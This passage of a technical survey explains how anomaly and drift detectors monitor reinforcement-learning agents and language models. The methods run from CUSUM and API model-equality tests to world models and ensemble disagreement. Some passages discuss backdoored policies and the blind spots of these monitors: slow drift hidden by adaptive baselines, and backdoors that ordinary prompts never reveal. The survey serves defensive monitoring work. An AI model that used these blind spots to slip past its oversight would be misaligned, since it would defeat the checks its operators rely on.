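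The slack $k$ is the amount of excess allowed at each step before $S_t$ increases. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $S_t$ from becoming negative during a long normal period and delaying the alarm for a later fault. The rule raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$, called the decision interval in the manual for the statistics program JMP.

With a slack of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a real fault that raises the mean score by 1.5 adds 1.0 to the sum per step and triggers an alarm after about 5 steps. A harmless shift that raises the mean by 0.8 adds only 0.3 per step, but it still triggers an alarm after about 17 steps because it lasts for the whole run.

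Operators usually choose $k$ and $h$ by the *average run length*, which the documentation for the statistics program SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. This average should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real shift. If scores during normal behaviour are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives an average run length of about 940 steps for the settings above. A clean 500-step run would then have a roughly 40% chance of a false alarm, and a higher chance if neighbouring scores are correlated, as an agent's usually are.

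Raising the slack to $k = 1$ has limited benefit. The fault then triggers an alarm after about 10 steps. On the new level, the sum now tends to fall by 0.2 per step, but by the same approximation random high scores would still trigger an alarm after about 100 steps on average. More slack makes sense only if novelty raises scores less than faults do. If a new level also raised the mean by 1.5, no choice of slack and alarm threshold could separate it from the fault. Persistently high scores are good evidence that something has changed, but a harmless change can also cause them.

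### Testing a language model after an update

With language models, an operator can avoid part of this problem by giving the old and new versions the same prompts. Any systematic difference in the outputs must then come from the model or the software that runs it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for users who reach a model only through a company's API and don't know whether the company has altered it. The test compares the API's outputs with reference outputs, which can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date.

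The test uses several outputs per prompt from each version and counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the versions are identical, an old and a new output should match about as often as two old ones or two new ones. For example, pairs from the same version might match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and old-new pairs at 9. The test statistic, before scaling, is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a value as large as 6, one can shuffle the outputs between the two groups many times and recompute the statistic each time.

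With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about three quarters of trials. The alterations were hidden watermarks and lower numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

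A detected difference isn't necessarily harmful. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour instead of the whole text. A scoring program rates each output between 0 and 1, for toxicity say. The test then works like a series of bets that the two versions' ratings differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

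$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the ratings of the old and new outputs, $\phi$ is a small network trained on earlier prompts to exploit any difference, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the operator tolerates. The test reports a shift when the wealth reaches 20. If the true change is within the tolerance, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. If $\phi(b)$ always exceeded $\phi(b')$ by 0.1, 32 prompts would be enough with zero tolerance, and 67 with a tolerance of 0.05.

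Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small stages and compared each stage with the original. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and its false positive rate stayed below 5%. In another experiment, the test needed 100 samples to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that was much better at translation in nearly all runs. The test worked as intended there, but a monitor with the same design would have raised an alarm about an improvement.

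For a maze agent, the equivalent would be to run the old and new versions through the same set of mazes. Differences in layout then wouldn't affect the comparison, but monitoring would become a test on selected mazes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used four benchmarks and applied the method of Gao and colleagues to companies that resell access to models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify the service, because the test covers only the samples it evaluated. Richter and colleagues likewise say that their test isn't designed to detect backdoors and other isolated changes that ordinary prompts may never reveal.

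### When the past is a poor baseline

An agent that keeps learning after deployment is supposed to change, so its distance from its early runs can grow even when nothing is wrong. An update has the same effect all at once, and it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples. After a single pass through the examples, more than half of the time their test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. An operator can record a new baseline after each update, but the detector has nothing to compare with during the recording, and anything the update broke becomes part of the new baseline.

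The mix of tasks can also change while the agent stays the same. In the earlier example, the wall-follower's drift score rose by 75% only because the new maze had more openings. A delivery robot's score could also rise in December if it gets many more long trips. Separate baselines for short and long trips would help if the log records the type of trip and each type has enough history. A completely new kind of task has no history to build a baseline from.

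Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour cannot reveal a fault that was present from the start. If the car from the traffic simulator had parked on the on-ramp from its first day, parking would be its normal behaviour. BehaviorGuard has a similar problem, since Yu and colleagues assume the defender downloads a finished policy that may already contain a backdoor. The defender still needs clean runs to build a baseline. If those runs come from the same policy, the baseline will include any drift the backdoor causes without its trigger.

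To keep up with harmless change, an operator may let the baseline update itself, for example with a moving average that shifts a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new observation. The detector then misses slow drift. If the behaviour moves by $d$ per step, its gap from the baseline settles at $d/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a drift of 0.001 standard deviations per step, the gap is 0.1 standard deviations, well below the CUSUM slack of 0.5. After 4,000 steps, the behaviour is four standard deviations from where it began, but the gap is still 0.1. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM rule would raise an alarm at around step 600, ignoring random variation.

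## How do learned models of normal trajectories score a new one?

The detectors in the previous section summarise old runs in a table or a running total. With enough logged runs, an operator can instead train a model of normal behaviour and score each new step by how poorly it fits the model. The model may describe single states, transitions between states, windows of several steps, or the agent's apparent goal. This choice largely determines which faults change the score, and so whether the detector monitors the agent or its environment.

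### Models of states

The simplest models treat each normal state as a point and learn the shape of the resulting cloud. Let $\mu$ be the average normal state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of a state is

$$M(s) = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Unlike the crude score in the first section, this score takes correlations into account. Suppose a moon lander normally descends fast when high up and slowly near the ground, so height and speed have a correlation of 0.9. A state in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average scores about 2.4. A state in which speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average but height is 1.5 below scores 45. Neither value is unusual alone, but together they suggest the lander is about to crash.

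Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this distance to the activations in the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy network. They group normal states by the action that the policy chose, fit one cloud per action $c$, and score a new state by its distance to the nearest cloud:

$$M(s) = \min_c \, (f(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s)-\mu_c)$$

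Here $f(s)$ is the list of activations. If every cloud follows a bell curve, the threshold comes from a standard statistical table. With 50 features, for example, at most 5% of normal states should score above 67.5. But real activations may not follow a bell curve.

A few outliers in the data can also stretch a cloud, so Zhang and colleagues tried a robust version that fits each cloud to the most compact part of its data. They tested both versions on sets in which half of the states were outliers. For an agent trained on the game Breakout, the plain version recognised images from another game, Asterix, no better than chance (50.4% accuracy), while the robust version reached 90.6%. But for an Asterix agent shown images from Space Invaders, the robust version scored only 46.4%. This may be because a policy network doesn't have to represent differences that never mattered in training, so strange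 images can produce ordinary activations.

The robust version may also raise more false alarms than its threshold is meant to allow. In the driving game Enduro, its accuracy was 95.9% for each of five of the six sets of outliers. A detector would get this result if it caught every outlier but also flagged about 8% of normal states.

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses a state into a short code and then reconstructs the state from it. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the score is the reconstruction error:

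$$A(s) = \lVert s - D(E(s)) \rVert^2$$

The reasoning is that a network trained only on normal states will reconstruct others badly. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a very flexible autoencoder may reconstruct some unfamiliar data as well as normal data. Even a very simple autoencoder can do so. Suppose the lander's autoencoder stores one number, the position along the line on which height and speed rise together. It would perfectly reconstruct a state ten standard deviations above average in both and score it 0, while the Mahalanobis score of that state is about 105.

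*Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description) skips the reconstruction. Ruff and colleagues introduced it in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018). A network $\phi$ learns to map all normal inputs close to one fixed point $c$, and the score of a new input is its distance from that point:

$$A(s) = \lVert \phi(s) - c \rVert^2$$

The network could trivially meet its training objective by mapping every input to $c$. Ruff and colleagues therefore leave out the components that make this easy, such as the constant terms added in each layer. Still, training does not force unfamiliar inputs to land far from $c$, because the training data contains none.

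None of these scores uses the agent's current action, and none isolates one term of the trajectory formula. The first state of a run depends only on the start term, but every later state also depends on the agent's earlier actions and the world's responses. A state detector therefore reacts to where the agent has ended up, regardless of the cause. It can also miss a faulty agent whose states all look normal, such as the wall-follower in the first section's maze table, which went right at five junctions but stayed on familiar squares. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in general, a detector of this kind is insensitive to any anomaly that leaves the overall distribution of states unchanged.

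The version that uses policy activations is a partial exception. If an update changes the network, familiar states can produce new activations, which raise the score even though the environment is the same. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they ran their detector during training, so they kept refitting the clouds on recent data. Refitting can hide a change in the agent, as any self-updating baseline can.

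### Models of transitions

A *forward model* $g$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the prediction error is the score:

$$A_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - g(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

The squared error is a version of the world term. If the true next state varies around the prediction with a fixed bell-shaped spread, the squared error equals the negative logarithm of $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, up to a scale and a constant. The model takes the action as given, so a foolish action with its usual consequences scores low. A slippery floor scores high even if the agent does everything right. A faulty agent can also raise the score, because it may try actions that are rare in the normal runs, and the model will predict their consequences badly.

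Plain prediction error also penalises ordinary randomness. Suppose a guard in the maze moves one square left or right at random. The best single prediction is that it stays where it is, which is wrong by one square every time. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for such variation. It trains several networks, and each outputs a bell curve over next states instead of a single prediction. The detector draws samples from all of them and, as Mittag and colleagues describe it, keeps only the smallest error:

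$$A_t = \min_{i,j} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(i,j)}_{t+1} \rVert, \qquad \hat s^{(i,j)}_{t+1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_i(s_t,a_t), \Sigma_i(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $i$ indexes the networks and $j$ the samples from each. The score is low if any sample comes close to what happened. With dozens of samples, one will usually land near the guard's true position, but probably none will if the guard jumps six squares.

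Taking the minimum error can hide the model's uncertainty, even when the model is right to be uncertain. Suppose PEDM is in an unfamiliar corridor and predicts a position with a spread of 10 squares, and the true position is 5 squares from the predicted average. The nearest of 100 samples will typically miss by only about 0.14 squares, so the step looks normal. (With many coordinates, a sample is much less likely to be close on all of them.) The spread among the networks' predictions could reveal the uncertainty, but the minimum error discards it.

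*DEEDEE* (2025) summarises a related family of methods that also model transitions but set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. The detector ranks each new error among the errors from held-out normal transitions and flags those near the top. This bounds the false alarm rate without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The bound holds only if the new normal transitions come from the same source as the held-out ones, which they don't in a new kind of level.

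Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, use a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps. It predicts the next observation from past observations alone, without the agent's action. Their detector trains five such models, draws eight samples from each, and averages the distance between the samples and the actual observation $o_t$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40} \sum_{i=1}^{40} \lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \rVert_1$$

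Leaving out the action changes what the score responds to. A model that doesn't receive the action has to predict the agent's choice as well as the consequence:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o_{1:t}) \, P(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a)$$

The score therefore combines the action term with the world term. This detector can catch a corrupted agent that PEDM would miss, but like the sum in the first section, it can't distinguish a faulty agent from a change in the environment, such as a slippery floor.

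Averaging also restores the penalty for randomness. Even if the samples describe the random guard perfectly, half of them are on the wrong side and miss by two squares, so the normal score is about 1. This penalty may contribute to the false alarms that Danesh and Fern report, which occur on the order of 10% of normal steps, a rate they call too high for practical use. They saw these false alarms even though all their normal runs came from the same unaltered simulators.

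They also varied how far ahead the model predicts. A slowly drifting sensor barely increases the error of a one-step prediction, because the recent observations have drifted too. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made the drift much easier to detect, but it delays the earliest possible alarm by the same number of steps.

### A world model that supplies its own threshold

All these scores need a threshold, and tuning one requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replace the threshold with an inequality between predictions from a single model. A *world model* is a forward model that some agents learn and then use to practise in simulation. Theirs, DreamerV2, keeps a summary $h_t$ of the run so far, including past actions, and describes the present situation with a compact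 code $z_t$. It can predict this code with or without the current image $x_t$. Replacing $h_t$ with an empty summary $h_0$ removes the history too, which gives four predictions:

| Prediction of the code | Uses the history | Uses the current image |
|---|---|---|
| $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | yes | yes |
| $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ | yes | no |
| $p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)$ | no | yes |
| $p(z_t \mid h_0)$ | no | no |

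At every step, the detector computes how far the full prediction lies from each of the others, using the KL divergence. A step counts as normal if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_t)\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_0)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_t|h_t,x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big)$$

The left side is the surprise, meaning how much the image changes what the model predicted from the history. The right side measures how much closer the model comes to its full prediction when given only the image than when given no information. In a familiar world, the model predicts well from the history and can make sense of the image, so the left side is small and the right side is large.

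In an example with invented values, an ordinary step has a surprise of 0.5. The full prediction is at a distance of 10 from the prediction made with no information and 3 from the prediction made from the image alone. The inequality holds, since 0.5 is less than 10 − 3 = 7. Then the agent turns its key in a door and the door stays shut. The image is familiar, so the right side is still 7, but the model predicted an open door from the history, so the surprise jumps to 9. The inequality fails and the detector raises an alarm. In a third case, the image shows something the model can't interpret. The image-only prediction is now 12 from the full prediction, so using the image alone is worse than using nothing. The right side becomes 10 − 12 = −2. The surprise is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the detector raises an alarm whatever its value.

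Because the history includes the agent's actions, the method mainly measures the world term, but it can also react to a strange image. It doesn't measure whether an action was sensible. The agent's own uncertainty was a poor substitute for the surprise, as Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the surprise and the randomness of the policy's choices.

They trained agents in normal versions of a gridworld with a locked door (MiniGrid), four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks (DeepMind Control), then changed the rules or the images. The AUROC below is for the surprise alone, while the false alarm rate is for the complete inequality:

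| Environments | False alarm rate | Highest AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 1% or less | 0.99, random teleportation | 0.73, lava around the goal |
| Atari | 1% or less | 0.99 or more, several changes | 0.71, boxer loses the use of one arm |
| DeepMind Control | 1% or less | 0.99 or more, several changes | 0.51, damped joints of a four-legged robot |

For comparison, the recurrent detector of Danesh and Fern had false alarm rates of 52% in MiniGrid and about 30% on average in Atari and DeepMind Control, even after tuning. The inequality raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses some changes in the physics and detects others late. Its alarm came about 53 steps late on average for the boxer's arm and about 113 steps late for the most strongly damped joints.

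The method still has a threshold, the right side of the inequality, but the formula fixes it in advance, so it needs no tuning. Zollicoffer and colleagues concede that the inequality is a useful approximation and not a strict guarantee. KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the method's inequality can fail even when nothing is novel.

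The low false alarm rates also come only from the unaltered training environments. In another test, reaching the goal no longer ended the run, so the agent wandered back and saw the far side of the door. This view had always been possible, but the agent had never had a reason to look, so the world model had hardly any data on it and the detector flagged it. When only contact with the disabled goal counted as truly new, the detector classified 49% of transitions correctly. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised this to 91%. A world model trained alongside a competent agent learns mainly the places the agent visits, so what the detector treats as normal depends partly on the agent's habits.

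### Models of whole windows

Some faults, such as a smudged camera lens, may not show in any single step. If a camera's small random errors stay their usual size but each starts to resemble the one before it, every reading is as plausible as before, and so is nearly every transition between readings.

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues designed for such cases, looks at the last ten states together. For each coordinate of the state it computes a long list of statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between neighbouring values. *DEEDEE* puts the number at 794 per coordinate. An *isolation forest* then scores each list. It consists of many random trees, each of which keeps splitting the data at random values until every point is alone. Unusual points tend to be alone after few splits. The standard score is

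$$A(x) = 2^{-\bar\ell(x)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar\ell(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a typical point among $n$. With 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A typical point scores 0.5, and one that is alone after four splits scores 0.76. DEXTER averages the scores over all coordinates.

On noise that changed only in its correlation over time, PEDM was often close to guessing, and DEXTER did better in most tests. PEDM usually did better on severe faults that show up in a single transition. DEXTER doesn't use actions, so it mixes the agent's contribution with the world's, much as the recurrent predictor does. It also scores each coordinate separately, so it could miss the lander that is low and fast, because its height and speed are each normal on their own. Averaging the scores can also hide a fault in one sensor. If one of 28 coordinates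 scores 0.76 and the rest score 0.5, the overall score is 0.509.

Even with a large library of statistics, the designer still has to guess what a fault will look like. Mittag and colleagues note that detectors of this type depend on the choice of features and the window length.

### Models of the agent's aim

Earlier, a sound agent walked round a pillar on the right while the reference policy preferred the left, and the comparison counted this as a large deviation. A detector that judges actions by their purpose can avoid this mistake. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary training. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward:

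$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The function $r_\theta$ is a neural network, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 over all possible runs in the environment. Training adjusts $r_\theta$ so that the normal runs become probable. After training, a low inferred reward indicates a possible anomaly. If each step lowers the reward by 1, a route with four extra steps is e⁴ (about 55) times less probable than the direct one. Two equally long routes round the pillar get the same score.

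This is still the action term, but it measures how well an action serves the inferred aim rather than how common the action is. Oh and Iyengar also estimate how certain the inferred reward is, so that the detector can pass doubtful cases to a human. This matters because different aims can explain the same behaviour. If the exit was always in the north-east corner, "reach the exit" and "go north-east" fit the old runs equally well. In a maze with the exit elsewhere, a detector that had inferred "go north-east" would penalise an agent for correctly heading to the exit.

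OIL-AD, by Wang and colleagues, approximates this approach without a model of the environment or any observed rewards. A network learns to imitate the normal agent, and the numbers it computes just before turning them into action probabilities serve as the values $q(s,a)$ of the actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,a')}}$$

The detector computes two features from these values over a sliding window. One is *action optimality*, the gap between the values of the chosen actions and those of the best ones. By the formula above, the gap at one step is the logarithm of the best action's probability divided by the chosen action's. For the wall-follower that goes right where it should go left, this is ln(0.97/0.01), or about 4.6. Action optimality is close to the action term of the first section, but measured against the best available action.

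*Sequential association* measures whether the agent is making progress. It is the rank correlation between time and the values of the states the agent visits, where a state's value is the average of $q$ over the policy's choices. These values should rise as the agent nears its goal. Five states with values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 give a correlation of 1, while 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 give 0.6. The correlation falls as much when the agent is blown off course as when it chooses a detour, so it reflects the environment as well as the agent. It also assumes the agent has a destination, so a patrol robot that walks in circles makes no progress by this measure even when it works perfectly. An isolation forest combines the two features into one decision.

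Both features suit agents with one clear goal. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). The F1 was 99.8% for lander runs by a worse policy and 80.4% for taxi detours in Chengdu, where normal trips had three destinations. It fell to 39.6% for ships off Australia, which head for many different places, and about seven in ten alarms were false. That was still better than all the other methods they tried. The variety of aims seems to cause the difficulty, and an open-ended environment would increase that variety.

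### Why low density does not mean abnormal

A *density model* estimates how probable each state or transition is under normal operation. Flagging whatever has low density can fail badly, because the model may give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than normal ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of image model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they had learned from.

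Even a perfect density model can score faulty states as more likely than normal ones. Suppose a robot has 100 independent sensor readings, each normally varying around 0 with a spread of 1. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a state is minus half the sum of the squared readings, which averages −50 in normal operation. If a fault makes every sensor sluggish and halves the spread, the average rises to −12.5. The faulty states have a higher density than virtually any normal state because they lie closer to the centre, so a detector that flags low density would miss them.

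One remedy is a two-sided test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed one in 2019 that measures how far the average log-density lies from its normal value. It would easily catch the sluggish sensors.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute that this explains the image results. Photographs of animals and vehicles hardly ever show house numbers, so the true density of a house number among them should be close to zero. The paper argues that the models estimated the density wrongly, and that even small errors can cause the failure. This is persuasive for images but applies less to the sluggish sensors, whose readings do lie within the normal range. Kamkari and colleagues, in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*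 (2024), offer another explanation, in which a model concentrates high density on a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. They detect such cases by combining the likelihood with an estimate of the region's local dimension.

A better model can't solve a further problem, which Le Lan and Dinh describe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). Density is probability per unit of some quantity, so it depends on how one describes the data. If $y$ is an increasing function of $x$, then

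$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x) \, \frac{dx}{dy}$$

Consider a drone whose speed $x$, as a share of its maximum, has the density $2x$ between 0 and 1. The same flights could be logged as kinetic energy, which grows with $x^2$, or as the power needed to overcome air resistance, which grows roughly with $x^3$:

| Quantity in the log | Density at speed 0.1 | Density at speed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.2 | 1.8 |
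| Energy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power | 6.7 | 0.74 |

Slow flight looks unusual in the first log, and fast flight in the third. The three logs contain the same information, and their densities are all exactly right. The Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of this problem. Changing the units does not affect it, but replacing a speed with its square does.

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of variables, because the factor $dx/dy$ appears in both densities and cancels. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) divides the likelihood under the normal model by the likelihood under a second model trained to capture only background features. The difficulty is then in building the second model, because somebody has to decide what counts as background.

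Some decision of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance without an assumption about which anomalies matter.

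## What does disagreement within an ensemble reveal?

PEDM discards the spread among predictions, but that spread can itself serve as an anomaly score. This kind of detector uses several models (an *ensemble*) trained on the same task and measures how much their outputs differ in the agent's current situation. It rests on the assumption that the anomalies worth catching occur where training data were scarce.

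The models start from different random weights and are usually trained on the data in different orders. Some detectors also give each model its own random sample of the data (a *bootstrap* sample). Training pushes every model towards the same output in states that occur often in the data, because any other output would increase its error. It does not correct the outputs in states unlike any in the data, so those outputs depend on each model's random starting weights and sample.

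For $M$ forward models, Mittag and colleagues use the variance of the predicted next states:

$$A_t = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict how far a step ahead will move the agent. In a familiar corridor, they predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 squares, which gives a variance of 0.004. In a new room, they predict 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4. The average is still 1.0, but the variance is 0.32. The score is 80 times higher only because the training data constrain the prediction less tightly in the new room. Stepping ahead may have been the right action in both places.

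The variance among five models' predictions is only a rough estimate. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the estimate is typically off by about 70% of the true value, and with two models by about 140%. This error is far too small to explain an eightyfold rise, but it could explain a doubling at a single step.

### Lack of data and chance

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or from something the log omits, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with cars on a highway. If the log omits speed, the distances cars cover in a given time vary for no visible reason, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the log includes speed but every car so far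 drove equally fast, the uncertainty about how far a faster car would travel is epistemic.

Disagreement should respond only to the epistemic kind. After enough data on the guard who randomly steps left or right, all five models make the same wrong prediction, that he stays put, so the score stays near zero. If each model outputs a spread $\sigma_m$ as well as an average $\mu_m$, the total variance splits into two parts:

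$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{chance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{lack of data}}$$

For the guard, the first part is 1 and the second is close to 0, so a detector that used the total would always flag him as anomalous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a filter that steers a robot away from situations outside its world model's training data. The filter uses only the second part, because using the total could make it too cautious about ordinary randomness.

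When the models are policies that output action probabilities, entropy takes the place of variance. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the measure, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the members:

$$H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m \pi_m(\cdot \mid s)\Big) - \frac1M \sum_m H\big(\pi_m(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

With two policies, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. At the pillar with equally long routes on either side, two policies that each go left half the time score 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, they score ln 2, the maximum for two policies. Policies can disagree like this even with plentiful data, because the reward is the same for both routes and each training run may settle on a different one. Two well-trained value functions would agree at the pillar, since both routes are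 worth the same.

### Early tests on value functions

Sedlmeier and colleagues used value functions, which here predict the future reward for each action in a state. Their ensemble was a single network with ten output layers on top of shared hidden layers. In some versions, each output layer was trained on each example with probability 0.7, and in others it was trained on every example. Another variant added the output of a fixed random network, which was meant to improve the uncertainty estimates. For comparison, they tested *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network. They ran that network many times on the same input and took the variance of the results.

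The agents trained in a gridworld with two rooms, starting on the left with the goal on the right. In the tests, the range of starting positions moved right and the range of goals moved left, one column at a time. The team also trained agents to land a spacecraft on a pad and then moved the pad. Every step in a shifted version counted as anomalous. In the gridworld, the ensembles' F1 score rose from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for a large one, and their best F1 in the lander was 0.903. Dropout was unreliable, with F1 scores between 0.020 and 0.738 in the gridworld and between 0.280 and 0.484 in the lander.

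The figure for the smallest shift is probably low partly because many runs labelled unfamiliar started from familiar layouts. Four of the five possible starting columns and four of the five goal columns were the same as in training, so if the draws were uniform, 64% of these runs began in a layout that training could also have produced. The threshold was also low, at one standard deviation above the average training score. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it.

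A year later, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ensembles with dropout and with DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units. They changed physical quantities such as gravity in two simulated balancing tasks, Cartpole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the game Pong. The table gives each method's best AUROC in any trial:

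| Task | Ensemble | DropConnect | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.780 |
| Pendulum | 0.619 | 0.726 | 0.727 |
| Pong | 0.910 | 0.828 | not tested |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles work best overall, partly because the ensembles' results varied least between trials, but the advantage is smaller than this conclusion suggests. In Cartpole with a longer pole, the ensemble averaged 0.883 over five trials and DropConnect averaged 0.880. In Pendulum, the ensemble came last. The Pendulum agent used a different training algorithm, which may matter, but the researchers call for more experiments on this.

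The two designs also measure different things. Sedlmeier and colleagues counted every shift as an anomaly, whether or not the agent could cope with it. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only on modified worlds in which the trained agent failed, so their figures do not cover alarms in new worlds that the agent handles well.

### The missing outcome

The variance formula for forward models uses the predicted next states but not the actual one. If the floor of the familiar corridor becomes slippery and a step ahead now carries the agent two squares, the five models still predict about one square, and their disagreement stays at 0.004. A detector based on prediction error would detect the extra square immediately. Disagreement rises only if the slides eventually take the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

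This may partly explain why disagreement had a lower mean AUROC than PEDM (0.720 compared with 0.874) in Mittag and colleagues' lander benchmark. They describe disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score.

Ensemble disagreement can be computed before the agent acts because it doesn't require the outcome, so a system can use it to reject an action or hand over control in time. The safety filter mentioned above does this by scoring transitions that the robot's world model has only predicted.

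### Tests on robot policies

*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) presents a system for laboratory robots that switches policies when its policy ensemble becomes uncertain. In three manipulation tasks on a seven-joint arm, the variance among the policies' actions tended to be lower in successful runs than in failed ones. Judging the variance over a longer time window delayed alarms and produced more false ones, while a shorter window was more likely to miss brief but critical periods of uncertainty.

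Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, studied large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training several of these from scratch would cost too much, so they took one pre-trained policy and fine-tuned it twice on the same data in different random orders. Such a policy starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an action by following a learned velocity. Under some regularity conditions, the KL divergence between two policies' action distributions depends only on the gap between their velocities:

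$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{r}{1-r}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_1(x_r, r) - v_2(x_r, r) \rVert^2 \, dr$$

Here $r$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), $x_r$ is the partly formed action of the first policy, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the velocities. The anomaly score estimates this integral in both directions and averages the results. Comparing one sampled action from each policy would be simpler, but two identical policies that go left or right at random would often seem to disagree. For three robot policies, the rank correlation between a task's score and its failure rate was between 0.44 and 0.71 with the velocity method, and between −0.12 and 0.50 with sampled actions.

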